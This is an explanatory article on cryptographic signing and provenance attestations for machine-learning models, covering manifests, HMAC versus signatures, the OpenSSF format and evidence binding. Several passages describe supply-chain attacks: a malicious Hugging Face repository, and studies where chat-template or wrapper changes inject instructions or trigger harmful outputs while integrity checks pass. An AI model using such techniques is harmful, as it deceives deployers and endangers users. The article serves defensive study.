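# Signed provenance attestations for machine-learning models: what they bind, and what HMAC does and does not guarantee

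## What is a signed attestation for a model, and why is one needed?

A provenance attestation for a machine-learning model is an authenticated statement that ties the model's name and version to the exact bytes of its files and to evidence about it, such as an evaluation report or a malware scan. "Authenticated" means that the statement comes with a cryptographic value that only someone holding the right key could have computed. Whoever receives the model can check this value, compare the files with the statement, and then decide whether to load it. The idea comes from ordinary software. Linux distributions have signed their packages for decades, as Nesbitt notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026).

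Models need something similar because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. The model passes between them through a hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle that stores and distributes models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that they built a signing tool because nothing on a hub indicated that an uploaded model matched what its trainers had intended, and nobody could trace the model back to its creator.

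### A model under a borrowed name

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found attackers exploiting that gap. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository in which the attackers had copied the model card (the page that describes a model) of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. Their only change was to add an instruction to run a script, which started the attack through a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`. On Windows the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it, eventually leading to a program that stole browser credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord keys.

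The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated, so the download count is not a count of victims. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two auto-generated patterns.

A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The attackers did not have OpenAI's private key, so they could not have produced a valid OpenAI signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), concludes more generally that if a producer signs all of its models, nobody can pass off another model as that producer's.

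A signature protects a user only if OpenAI signs every release, the user knows that it does, and the user's software rejects anything OpenAI hasn't signed. Otherwise a missing signature looks normal, since many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of a model's origin, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The attackers could also have signed the repository with their own key, and a program that checks only whether a signature is valid, without checking whose it is, would have accepted it.

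A signature would not have revealed the malware either. Even a complete record of the repository's bytes would have left out part of the attack, because the harmful command was hosted on an outside site, where the attackers could replace it without changing any file on Hugging Face.

### The example: Northlake and the hospital

In a fictional example, the lab Northlake is the *producer* of a model named triage-7b, which it releases first as version 2.2 and later as version 2.3. Each version has three files: the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units that the model processes) and a configuration file. Two pieces of evidence accompany each version, an evaluation report from an outside *evaluator* and a malware-scan report. A *hub* stores the files and reports. The *verifier* is a hospital's deployment gate, a program that decides whether triage-7b may load.

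The hospital has no direct connection to Northlake's training cluster, so everything it receives comes through the hub. An attacker may have broken into the hub or into Northlake's account there.

### The cryptographic parts

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output called the *digest*. SHA-256, for example, produces a 256-bit digest. Computing a digest takes no key, so the hospital can compute d1, the digest of the weights, and e1, the digest of the evaluation report, itself. If someone alters one byte of the weights, the digest will no longer be d1.

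There are more possible files than digests, so some different files must have the same digest. *Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find two such files. For an ideal 256-bit function, the generic search takes on the order of 2^128 computations, far more than any computer can perform. The property matters most against insiders. Somebody at Northlake who could find collisions could prepare a harmless and a harmful weights file with the same digest, send the harmless one to the evaluator and ship the other. An outsider who wants to replace the published weights has a harder task, because the replacement must match d1, the digest Northlake already fixed. The generic search for such a file takes about 2^256 computations.

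A digest doesn't identify who produced it, so an attacker who replaces the weights on the hub can also replace the digest printed beside them. A *message authentication code* addresses this with a secret key that the maker and checker share. The maker computes a *tag* from the key and the message, and the checker recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two. HMAC is a widely used code of this kind, built from a hash function. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag for a new message. Because checking a tag takes the same key as making one, anyone who can check tags can also make them.

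*Public-key signatures* separate the ability to sign from the ability to verify. Northlake signs with a private key that it keeps to itself, and the hospital, the evaluator and everyone else can only verify, using the public key. In practice, software hashes the content to a short digest and signs that instead of the full content. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning artifacts, describes this procedure for Sigstore, an open-source signing framework. The hash must therefore be collision-resistant, because a signature on the harmless file's digest would also be valid for a harmful file with the same digest. Many web services also call an HMAC tag a "signature", which is unfortunate because it obscures who could have made the value.

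A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner, so the hospital needs another way to learn whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed record in which an issuer, the certificate authority, binds a public key to a name. The hospital then has to trust the issuer and obtain the issuer's public key by a safe route. A producer can also issue a certificate to itself, but the hospital still has to confirm that the key belongs to that producer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

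### Four properties that people run together

"The model is verified" can mean at least four things, and a mechanism may establish one without the others. The table phrases each as a question the hospital could ask.

| Property | Test | Digest from a trusted list | HMAC tag | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Are these the same bytes that the statement lists? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Origin authentication | Did a holder of Northlake's key make this statement? | No | Yes, for those who share the key | Yes |
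| Non-repudiation | Could the hospital convince a judge who trusts neither side? | No | No | Yes, barring a stolen key |
| Freshness | Is this still Northlake's current statement? | No | No | No |

The fake Privacy Filter had no integrity problem, because users received exactly the bytes that the attackers had uploaded. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes the same point about lockfiles, which record the digests of a software project's dependencies. A matching digest shows that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded the digest, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with.

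Origin authentication can establish which key or account was used, but not whether its owner used it. Some package registries sign whatever their users upload, and Nesbitt observes that a release pushed with a stolen access token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. In the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package, the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations did not stop the first batch, but they let investigators tell the two routes apart afterwards.

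Non-repudiation matters when something goes wrong. Suppose triage-7b harms a patient and Northlake denies having vouched for the evaluation report. If the hospital has only an HMAC tag, Northlake can answer that the hospital held the same key and could have computed the tag itself. If the report was signed, Northlake would have to argue that somebody stole its private key or that the key was never its own.

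No column guarantees freshness, because an old statement still verifies. If Northlake publishes version 2.3 to fix a flaw in 2.2, a compromised hub can keep serving 2.2 with its genuine signature, and verification will succeed. CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which is fair provided the consumer checks the signature. But a distributor can also withhold an update. To guard against that, the hospital needs information about time or versions that no signature on 2.2 contains.

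### Name, bytes and signer

The string "triage-7b", the digest d1 and the identity "Northlake" are three separate things, and using one in place of another causes much confusion.

Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, controls who may push to a repository but lets users enter any name as the author of a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a commit made under Elon Musk's name and email address, which would link to his profile on GitHub. Hugging Face therefore lets users sign commits with a key they have registered, and marks those commits as verified.

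A digest, by contrast, identifies exact bytes and carries no other information. If Northlake corrects one line of the configuration file and keeps the version number, the digest changes but the name doesn't. An untouched copy of triage-7b uploaded under a new name still has the same digest.

The signer of a model need not be its maker. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates the company's badge for signed models with the catalogue page of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained but NVIDIA signed. The signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but users must trust NVIDIA that they match what Meta released. When a third party compresses a model so that it runs on smaller machines, the bytes change as well as the signer, though the model keeps its familiar name. A signature on the compressed file establishes where that file came from. As *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*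 (Liu and Tsai, 2026) stresses, it does not establish that the file is a faithful version of the original.

### Claims and claimants

CoSAI's *claimant model* describes what the hospital should believe once a signature checks out. Every attestation has the form "such-and-such is true of model X, as attested by identity A". The consumer first decides whether to trust A for this sort of claim, then validates the signature, and only then treats the content as A's claim. If A turns out to have made a false claim, the consumer trusts A less from then on. CoSAI approved its paper on the claimant model in September 2025. OASIS, the standards body that hosts CoSAI, announced the public release that November in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

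CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- *Integrity claims* give a model's digest. Northlake attests that triage-7b 2.3 consists of files with these digests.
- *Provenance claims* give a process and its inputs. Northlake attests that it produced version 2.3 by a certain training procedure from certain data and a certain base model.
- *Generic property claims* cover everything else, such as a test score. Northlake can attest to the score, or the evaluator can do so in an attestation of its own, since CoSAI allows other parties to add claims about somebody else's model.

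The hospital can test some of these claims much more easily than others. It can recompute a digest within minutes to check that the files match the claim. It could reproduce a score with some effort if it had access to the test data. For the training history, it mostly has to take Northlake's word. The model card doesn't help, because a card may describe a modified copy of another model as trained from scratch, as Help Net Security points out. Under the claimant model, the penalty for a false claim is lower trust in future, which applies only after someone discovers the falsehood. The penalty therefore works best for claims that are easy to check, where the hospital depends least on Northlake's honesty.

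CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But its paper also suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. That seems backwards, because if nobody else can forge Northlake's signature, Northlake will find it harder to disown a bad release.

### Where practice stands

Model signing is a recent practice. NVIDIA says it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that it was the first major model hub to do so. In April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues released version 1.0 of the model-signing library through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) describes the accompanying format, in which one signature, stored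 in a separate file, covers a list of all the model's files and their digests. The signing options it lists range from company certificates to bare key pairs. All of them are public-key methods, so the format does not cover attestations with an HMAC tag.

Kaggle, Google's hub, has probably only trialed OMS, although it is often listed as an adopter on weak evidence. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states that the partners "integrated" OMS into NGC and Kaggle, but then describes an experiment with Kaggle and a "prototyped implementation". In the prototype, Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site. OpenSSF doesn't give the number of signed models or a date for a general launch.

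IBM followed in October 2025 with its Granite 4.0 models. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, reports IBM's claim that these were the first models in the world with both ISO 42001 certification and a cryptographic signature. NVIDIA had signed models earlier, so IBM can only be the first to have both. IBM's *Signature verification* has users check for one specific IBM identity, which is the right test. It also describes model signing as an experimental feature whose details may change.

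Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, has taken a different approach. Besides signed commits, it introduced trusted publishing. *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) describes how an automated build system can upload a model by proving which workflow it is running, so there is no stored password to steal. This authenticates the upload to Hugging Face but does not give the hospital a signature on the model that it could check without relying on the hub. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for June 2026 lists the publishing feature but nothing on model signatures. Producers can still sign their models without waiting for the hub, because an OMS signature is an ordinary file that they can upload with the weights.

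The NVIDIA and IBM signatures belong to the lowest of CoSAI's three maturity levels, which covers basic integrity of the files under a known identity. The higher levels, which link a model to its ancestors and attach structured claims that can be checked against a policy, are mostly still plans. In an interview for OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, looks ahead to the same treatment for datasets and agent workflows.

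*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how models reach the servers that run them, found that producers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual". The closest it found to an automatic check is a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, the common system for managing server workloads. The add-on verifies OMS signatures for workloads that an operator has labelled, and Red Hat ships a version of it. A hospital that installs no such check will load triage-7b even if nobody has signed it.

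## How are a model's many files reduced to a digest that can be checked?

Northlake could pack triage-7b into one archive and hash that. Signing tools for models usually hash each file separately instead, and then hash the resulting list. This list, the *manifest*, gives the path and digest of every file. For version 2.3 the procedure has five steps:

1. List the files: `weights.safetensors`, `tokenizer.json` and `config.json`.
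2. Hash each file with SHA-256. This gives d1 for the weights, d2 for the tokenizer and d3 for the configuration.
3. Sort the entries by path. Two computers may list the same directory in different orders, and without sorting they would produce different lists from identical files.
4. Encode the list as bytes in one fixed way that keeps every path apart from its digest. If the encoding ran them together, two different lists could produce the same bytes.
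5. Hash the encoded list. The result is the *root digest*, R.

```
config.json            d3
tokenizer.json         d2
weights.safetensors    d1

R = SHA-256(encoded list)
```

Suppose someone now changes one byte of the tokenizer. Its digest changes from d2 to d2′, while d1 and d3 stay the same. This changes the second line of the list, so the root becomes R′. The hospital can tell from R alone that something in the release differs, but it needs the whole manifest to identify the tokenizer as the file that changed. Swapping the names of two files also changes R, because the list includes the paths.

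CoSAI recommends using the root digest as a single value by which other documents can refer to a model. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by ralphbean, a developer on the OpenSSF signing project, applies this to later attestations, each of which identifies the model by its root. The outside evaluator could then attest to triage-7b months after its release without changing Northlake's signature. Everyone has to compute the root in the same way, because a different hash function, sort order or set of skipped files gives a different root for the same directory.

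### Why one signature covers the whole list

Northlake could also sign each of the three files separately. Suppose it did, and version 2.3 renumbered the tokenizer's text units. An attacker who controls the hub could then serve the weights and configuration of 2.3 with the tokenizer of 2.2. All three signatures would be valid, even though Northlake never released this combination, and the model would misread its input. Red Hat lists this mixing of signed files among the drawbacks of per-file signing. CoSAI adds that users would have to fetch and check a separate signature for every file.

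With one signature over the whole manifest, the attack fails because the 2.3 weights and the 2.2 tokenizer together match neither version's manifest. The old tokenizer doesn't match the digest in the 2.3 manifest, and the new weights don't match the digest in the 2.2 manifest.

Signing a single archive would also prevent mixing, but then a one-line change to the configuration would force Northlake to hash all the weights again. With a manifest, Northlake hashes the new configuration file, reuses d1 and d2, and signs the new list. A single archive would also force the hospital to read everything to check even one file. It would not require loading the entire model into memory, as Red Hat claims, because SHA-256 reads its input in small blocks and can process a file of any size with little memory.

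A manifest also allows partial checks. In CoSAI's example, a hub offers the same weights in several file formats, and a user needs only one. The user can check the signature on the manifest and then hash just the files in that format. This is safe only if the program that loads the model cannot reach the unchecked files.

### Checking one part of a large model

Large models are split into several weight files, called shards. Red Hat reports that Hugging Face recommends shards of around 20 GB. A 640 GB model would then have 32 shards, and its manifest would list 32 digests of 32 bytes each, about 1 KB in total. To check one shard, a server verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes that shard's 20 GB and compares the result with its entry, without reading the other 620 GB.

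A *Merkle tree* arranges the digests differently. Each leaf is the digest of one piece of data, and each node above is the hash of its two children, up to a single root. For the three files of triage-7b, with p as padding for the missing fourth leaf and ‖ for joining two values, the tree is:

```
A    = H(d3 ‖ d2)
B    = H(d1 ‖ p)
root = H(A ‖ B)
```

To check the weights against this root, the hospital needs the weights, p and A, but not d2 or d3. Changing the tokenizer changes d2, A and the root, but not B. In general, checking one leaf out of n requires about log₂ n other digests, whereas checking one entry in a flat list requires the whole list.

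For 32 shards the saving is trivial, because the server must hash 20 GB either way, but it becomes large when the pieces are small. *Sentry*, whose software hashes models on graphics processors (GPUs), uses blocks of 8,192 bytes by default, which would divide the same 640 GB model into about 78 million pieces.

| Pieces | Data to hash for one piece | Digests needed, flat list | Digests needed, Merkle tree |
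|---|---|---|---|
| 32 shards of 20 GB | 20 GB | 32 (1 KB) | 5 (160 bytes) |
| 78 million blocks of 8,192 bytes | 8,192 bytes | 78 million (2.5 GB) | 27 (864 bytes) |

A tree also makes small updates require less computation, since only the nodes between the changed block and the root need new values. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, Intel Labs, 2025) proposes reusing the unchanged branches across fine-tuned versions of a model. Little can be reused if fine-tuning has altered every weight.

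With a Merkle tree, unlike a flat list, the software should hash leaves and inner nodes differently, for example by starting the input with a different byte for each type. Otherwise an attacker could present the two digests under a node as if they were the contents of a file.

### The OpenSSF format, layer by layer

OMS uses a flat manifest and wraps it in three layers, with the file digests at the centre. The OMS library can compute these digests with the hash function SHA-256 or BLAKE2, over whole files or parts of files.

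These digests go in an *in-toto statement*, a standard record that attaches claims to digests. In-toto is an open framework for recording the steps by which software is made. CoSAI also considered formats for software inventories, media provenance and container images, and decided that they do more than a model signature requires. The in-toto statement can be extended, so a producer could later add a model card as a field.

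The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) format wraps the statement and its signature in one file, so users don't have to handle two.

The outermost layer is the *Sigstore bundle*, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. If Northlake signs with a bare key, the bundle contains the public key. If it signs with a company certificate, the bundle contains the chain of certificates. If it signs through Sigstore, the bundle contains a short-lived certificate and the details of an entry in a transparency log, a public append-only record of signing events. The log entry lets the hospital verify the signature after the certificate expires, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The hospital must also confirm that the key in the bundle is Northlake's.

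The bundle's default filename is `model.sig`. CoSAI prefers a separate file to a signature inside the weights file because every model format would have to support an embedded signature, and the number of formats keeps growing.

To verify the model, the hospital's software checks the signature, extracts the expected digests, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the expected digests. Red Hat demonstrates this on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B by signing the model, verifying it successfully, deleting `config.json` and verifying again. The tool then reports "Signature mismatch", which is slightly misleading because the signature and the list it covers are unchanged, but the directory no longer matches the list. An operator who sees this message should first look for missing or incomplete files.

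### Ignored, added and linked files

The tool also has to identify which files in a directory belong to the model. A Git clone contains a `.git` folder whose contents vary between clones, so including it would make verification fail even when the model is unchanged. The OMS library skips Git-related paths by default, according to its README, *model transparency*, and its command for computing a digest follows the same rules. IBM tells its users to exclude `.git` and `.gitattributes` explicitly, and to download the weights with Git's extension for large files, since a plain clone may contain small placeholders instead of the weights.

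An attacker can change an ignored file without changing R, which is harmless as long as the loader never reads the file. The hospital should therefore set the list of ignored paths itself or take it from the signed statement. If the list came from an unsigned file on the hub, an attacker could add the tokenizer to it.

If an attacker leaves Northlake's three files alone and adds a fourth to the directory, which the loader picks up automatically, a program that only checks the files listed in the manifest will find nothing wrong. The hospital's gate must also check that every file in the directory is either listed or deliberately ignored. IBM tells users to make sure they have added no files before they verify. CoSAI suggests that hubs could also reject uploads containing components that the manifest leaves out.

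Some additions are legitimate, such as the evaluator's later attestation. If Northlake's manifest covered a file that collects attestations, every new entry would break the signature on the model. In December 2025, ralphbean (2025) proposed that the library leave attestation files out by default, with an option to include them. The release *model-signing 1.1.1* came out in October 2025, before the proposal, so its users have to exclude the files themselves. When these files are left out, someone can delete an attestation without causing a failure, so a hospital that wants an evaluation report for every model needs a separate rule requiring one.

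A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to a file elsewhere. Maruseac and colleagues don't discuss symbolic links in their introduction to OMS, but any verifier needs a rule for them. If the software hashes only the path in the link, the digest doesn't protect the target's contents. If it follows the link and hashes the target, the digest is correct at that moment, but the target may be in a folder that other programs can write to. The cautious choice for the hospital is to refuse links or to copy their targets into the model's directory before hashing.

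### Files outside the list

A matching digest is evidence only about the bytes that were hashed. If Northlake signed only the weights, the signature would stay valid after any change to the tokenizer or configuration. Two 2026 studies show how much an attacker can do with the files that such a check leaves out.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, described a running system by a manifest of its main components, including the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the software dependencies. They left out the *chat template*, which formats a conversation into the text the model receives. When they inserted an instruction through the template, the manifest check still passed every time, although 77.5% of the 120 outputs changed. The check also passed when they raised the sampling temperature, a setting for how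 random the answers are, which changed 33.3% of outputs. They concluded that a manifest check detects changes to the components it covers and no others.

A further test used a template change that took effect only on certain inputs. On the ordinary test suite, the changed system made the same decisions as the original. On 58 inputs chosen to trigger the change, 86.2% of the outputs were harmful, compared with a baseline of 13.3% on the ordinary suite. The manifest check passed in both cases.

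Su and colleagues used plain hashes as a simple stand-in for signed attestations, so these results don't reveal a flaw in OMS. If the chat template is a file in triage-7b's directory, an OMS signature over the whole directory covers it. If the hospital's server takes its template from a startup option or a database, no signature by Northlake can cover it, and the hospital needs its own manifest for those settings.

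The second study is about *wrappers*, the scripts that prepare a model's input and edit its output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) paired a harmless-looking wrapper with a specially prepared configuration file. Together the two files altered what users saw without changing the model, so a digest of the weights would still match. They evaluated the attack on fifteen deployments of open and closed models. The wrapper often belongs to the application rather than to the model's release, so even a producer who signs every file in the release may never have seen it.

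Testing a system's behaviour is a poor substitute for listing all its components in the manifest. Su and colleagues altered six components listed in their manifest, one at a time, and the manifest check caught every change. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that they used to judge output quality, accepted 94.1% of the outputs from the altered systems. Their paper also proves a general limit on such tests. Let ε be the average distance between the output distributions of the original and the altered system on the test inputs, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If a test examines N outputs, its chance of flagging the altered system exceeds its chance of flagging the original by at most Nε. With ε = 0.001 and 120 outputs, that is at most 12 percentage points. Comparing digests works for any ε, including ε = 0, where no number of tests will help.

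However, a failed comparison doesn't show whether the change matters. When Su and colleagues paraphrased the system prompt, the check failed even though every decision stayed the same. A hospital that lists more components will catch more attacks but also have to review more harmless updates.

### What hashing costs

*Sentry* reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the hash function. The study measured the model at 8.6 GB, so the slowest rate is about 0.33 GB per second. If triage-7b has seven billion parameters of two bytes each, hashing its 14 GB at that rate would take about 42 seconds. A hospital that installs a new version every few months will hardly notice this delay, but it matters more to a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises and checks the model each time.

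*Sentry* shortens the delay by hashing the model in GPU memory with a Merkle tree. Its main tests compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with a 64-core AMD processor. The variant that reads each layer's values in place in memory was usually the fastest, running 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The top figure is for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. Gains with SHA-256 were smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across all variants on that GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached a 52-fold speedup with SHA-256 on GPT2-XL.

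Part of the speedup comes from the tree rather than the GPU. The CPU baseline hashed the model as one sequential stream, which left most of its 64 cores idle. If the CPU hashed separate files or blocks in parallel, as CoSAI suggests for large models, the speedup would be smaller.

Reading GPT2-XL's layers in place took 54 MB of extra memory, while a variant that first copies them into one continuous block needed 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself. Signing the digest takes about 9 milliseconds. *Sentry*'s digest covers only the model's numerical parameters, so Northlake would still need an ordinary manifest for the tokenizer and configuration.

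For datasets, which change more often, *Sentry* uses *lattice hashing*. The software hashes each record and adds the results as vectors, discarding any overflow. To replace a record, it subtracts the old hash and adds the new one. The order of the records doesn't affect the digest, which suits training data that arrives shuffled. But additive hashes need longer digests than ordinary ones for the same security, because an attacker can search for a set of records whose hashes add up to the right total. *Sentry*'s 64-byte digest would need careful analysis before anyone relied on it against an attacker who can choose many of the records.

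For larger models, Spoczynski and Melara report that SHA-256 verification of 100 GB takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. These figures are better read as estimates than as benchmark results. The CPU figure doesn't entirely agree with another in the same study, which gives 50 to 100 hours for checking 10,000 models of 50 GB one after another on a CPU. At that speed, 100 GB would take only 36 to 72 seconds.

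The GPU figure also depends on where the model is initially stored. Spoczynski and Melara give 32 GB per second for the connection between main memory and the GPU, so copying 100 GB takes at least three seconds before the last block can be hashed. A model of that size doesn't fit into the 48 to 80 GB of memory on the GPUs they describe, so their software would have to load and hash it in chunks.

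## How does one statement bind the model's name, its files and its evidence?

The root digest R identifies the three files of triage-7b 2.3, but it contains neither the model's name nor any test results. Northlake brings these together in a *statement* and computes one tag or signature over the whole record. For version 2.3 the statement could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "model-release/v1",
  "name": "triage-7b",
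  "version": "2.3",
  "artifact": "R",
  "evidence": [
    { "role": "evaluation-report",
      "mediaType": "application/json",
      "digest": "e1",
      "producedBy": "evaluator" },
    { "role": "malware-scan",
      "mediaType": "text/plain",
      "digest": "e2",
      "producedBy": "northlake" }
  ],
  "issued": "2026-09-01",
  "expires": "2026-12-01",
  "producer": "northlake"
}
```

R, e1 and e2 stand for SHA-256 digests. The statement contains only the digests of the reports, so it stays small however long the reports are, and Northlake can publish it without publishing them. Each report has its own digest, so the hospital can check the malware scan without having the evaluation report.

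### What each field prevents

An attacker on the hub can change anything outside the authenticated bytes. Leaving a field out of the statement is no safer, because the hospital must then get that information from a filename or a web page, which the attacker may also control.

| Field missing or unauthenticated | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Type | Present another record made with the same key, such as an internal test record, as a release statement |
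| Name | Answer a request for triage-7b with a different Northlake model and its genuine statement |
| Version | Label version 2.2 as version 2.3 |
| Artifact digest | Attach the statement to any files |
| Evidence role | Pass off a speed test as the clinical evaluation |
| Media type | Make the hospital open a report in a different program, where a specially prepared file shows different contents |
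| Evidence digest | Replace a report with a forged one |
| Evidence producer | Pass off Northlake's own test as the outside evaluator's |
| Issue time | Make an old statement look new |
| Expiry | Keep an old statement in use indefinitely |
| Producer | Sign a copy of the statement with another key and release triage-7b as their own work |

The key proves who made the statement. Anyone can write "northlake" in the producer field, so the gate must check that the key belongs to the producer named there. If the hospital also accepted models from a second lab and skipped this check, that lab could issue statements in Northlake's name. The name and version protect the hospital only if the gate compares them with those of the model it asked for.

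DSSE, the envelope that OMS uses, deliberately leaves one field unprotected, the sender's optional hint about which key to try. Since an attacker can change the hint, the *DSSE Protocol* (2024) allows verifiers to use it only to narrow their search for the right key, never for a security decision.

### A good report for the wrong version

Suppose version 2.2 did well in its evaluation and version 2.3 did badly. Version 2.2 has the root digest R0, and its evaluation report has the digest e0. Someone at Northlake puts e0 into the statement for 2.3, either to hide the bad result or because the release script still points to the old file. The gate then checks three things:

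1. The tag or signature on the statement is valid, because Northlake made it.
2. The files on disk have the root digest R, which matches the statement.
3. The evaluation report has the digest e0, which also matches the statement.

Every check passes, although the report is about a different model. The statement fixes the report's bytes, but the report must also contain the root digest of the model the evaluator tested. With this two-way binding, the gate finds that R0 in the report does not match R in the statement, and rejects the release. A name and version number in the report would protect less well, because Northlake could change the files after the test and keep the number.

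*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) gives a similar example from software, in which a correct test is tied to the wrong version of the code. Koch proposes admitting evidence only if its type, reference and digest all match the item under review.

Northlake could still edit the old report, replace R0 with R and list the digest of the edited file. The evaluator can prevent this by signing the report. Northlake can then choose which reports to attach, but it can't alter them. The evaluator also needs access to the files to compute R. If Northlake only lets the evaluator query a running copy of the model, the evaluator has to use whatever value Northlake supplies.

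The two links avoid a circular dependency if the steps are done in order. Northlake first hashes the model files to get R. The evaluator then tests the files and writes R into the report. Finally, Northlake hashes the report to get e1 and puts both digests into the statement. This order would be impossible if the manifest included the report, because computing R would require a finished report that already contained R.

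With exact matching, the evaluator's report no longer fits after a one-line correction to the configuration, even though the weights are the same. The hospital could accept any report on the same weights, but Su and colleagues' experiments with altered chat templates are a good reason not to.

A compressed copy of triage-7b has the same problem if the evaluator tested the full-size model. For this case, Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a separate signed record containing the hash of the original weights, the hash of the compressed file and the size of the errors that compression introduced in each layer. The hospital can then trace the report to the original model and decide whether the report is still good enough evidence for the copy.

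Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, automate the link from the test result to the model. Their system, Laminator, runs the test in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of a processor that is meant to be safe even from the machine's owner. The test program hashes the model M and the test set D as it loads them, and then computes the accuracy A. The processor signs all of this together, in a hardware attestation that also identifies the program:

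```
Sign("AccAtt", h(M), h(D), A)
```

Northlake could run such a test on its own machine. The hospital would then need to trust the processor's manufacturer, but it would not need to trust Northlake to copy the right digest. The hospital would also need to know what is in D, since a high score on an easy test set means little. Duddu and colleagues therefore have outside certifiers vouch for the test sets.

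### A bad report that nobody attaches

Northlake can also hide a bad result by leaving it out. Suppose the evaluator wrote two reports on version 2.3, one with good results for adult patients (e1) and one with bad results for children (e3), and Northlake lists only e1. Both links still hold, because e1 is genuine and contains R. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), which uses signed statements to record the work of AI coding agents, acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact.

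An attacker on the hub would find it harder to omit evidence. If they delete the scan report, e2 is still in the statement, so the gate can detect that a listed file is missing.

To notice what Northlake left out, the hospital needs a list of its own. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, measures the coverage of a set of records as

```
C = M / N
```

where N is the number of records that should exist and M is the number of those for which a valid record is present. Suppose the hospital requires an evaluation on adults, an evaluation on children and a malware scan. Then N = 3 and M = 2, so C is 2/3 and the gate refuses the model. If the gate had taken N from Northlake's statement, it would have calculated 2/2 = 1, because the missing report would have disappeared from both numbers. Brömme therefore insists that N come from an independent source. For the hospital, this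 means that *the verifier must list the evidence it requires* before it looks at the statement, and must reject the model if anything on the list is missing.

The list has to be specific, because the report on adults alone would satisfy a requirement for "an evaluation report". The hospital should name the role, the acceptable evaluators and preferably the digest of the test set.

Even then, Northlake could commission five evaluations on children and attach the best one. The hospital could ask the evaluator for every report it has written on R. The evaluator could also sign Northlake's statement. DSSE allows several signatures on the same content, and a verifier can require a minimum number from different keys. An evaluator who sees that its bad report is missing can refuse to sign. Neither measure helps if Northlake went to five different evaluators and the hospital knows of only one.

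When a good and a bad report on the same question both reach the gate, the good one must not cancel the bad one. Koch calls letting it do so the "any-pass anti-pattern" and accepts a claim only if no report on it shows a failure or an error.

### Different records with the same bytes

HMAC and signature algorithms work on bytes, so Northlake has to encode the statement as bytes first. With a careless encoding, one tag can be valid for two different records. Suppose a scan record consists of a version number and the number of failed checks, and the software joins the two without a separator:

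```
version "2.3",   failed "11"   ->   2.311
version "2.31",  failed "1"    ->   2.311
```

Northlake authenticates a record in which version 2.3 failed eleven checks. An attacker can present the same tag with a record in which version 2.31 failed only one, without breaking the hash function, because both pairs of fields join to form the same input, `2.311`. A separator such as a comma solves the problem only if no field can contain a comma. Writing the length before each field works for any content, since the two records become `3:2.3 2:11` and `4:2.31 1:1`.

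Sharif's draft has a weakness of this kind. It joins all the weight *tensors* (arrays of numbers) and hashes the result without their shapes, so a 2×3 array can have the same hash as a 3×2 array. The draft's alternative for very large models hashes each layer separately, which binds the boundaries between layers but not the shapes. Hashing whole files, as OMS does, avoids the problem when the files store the shapes, as safetensors files do.

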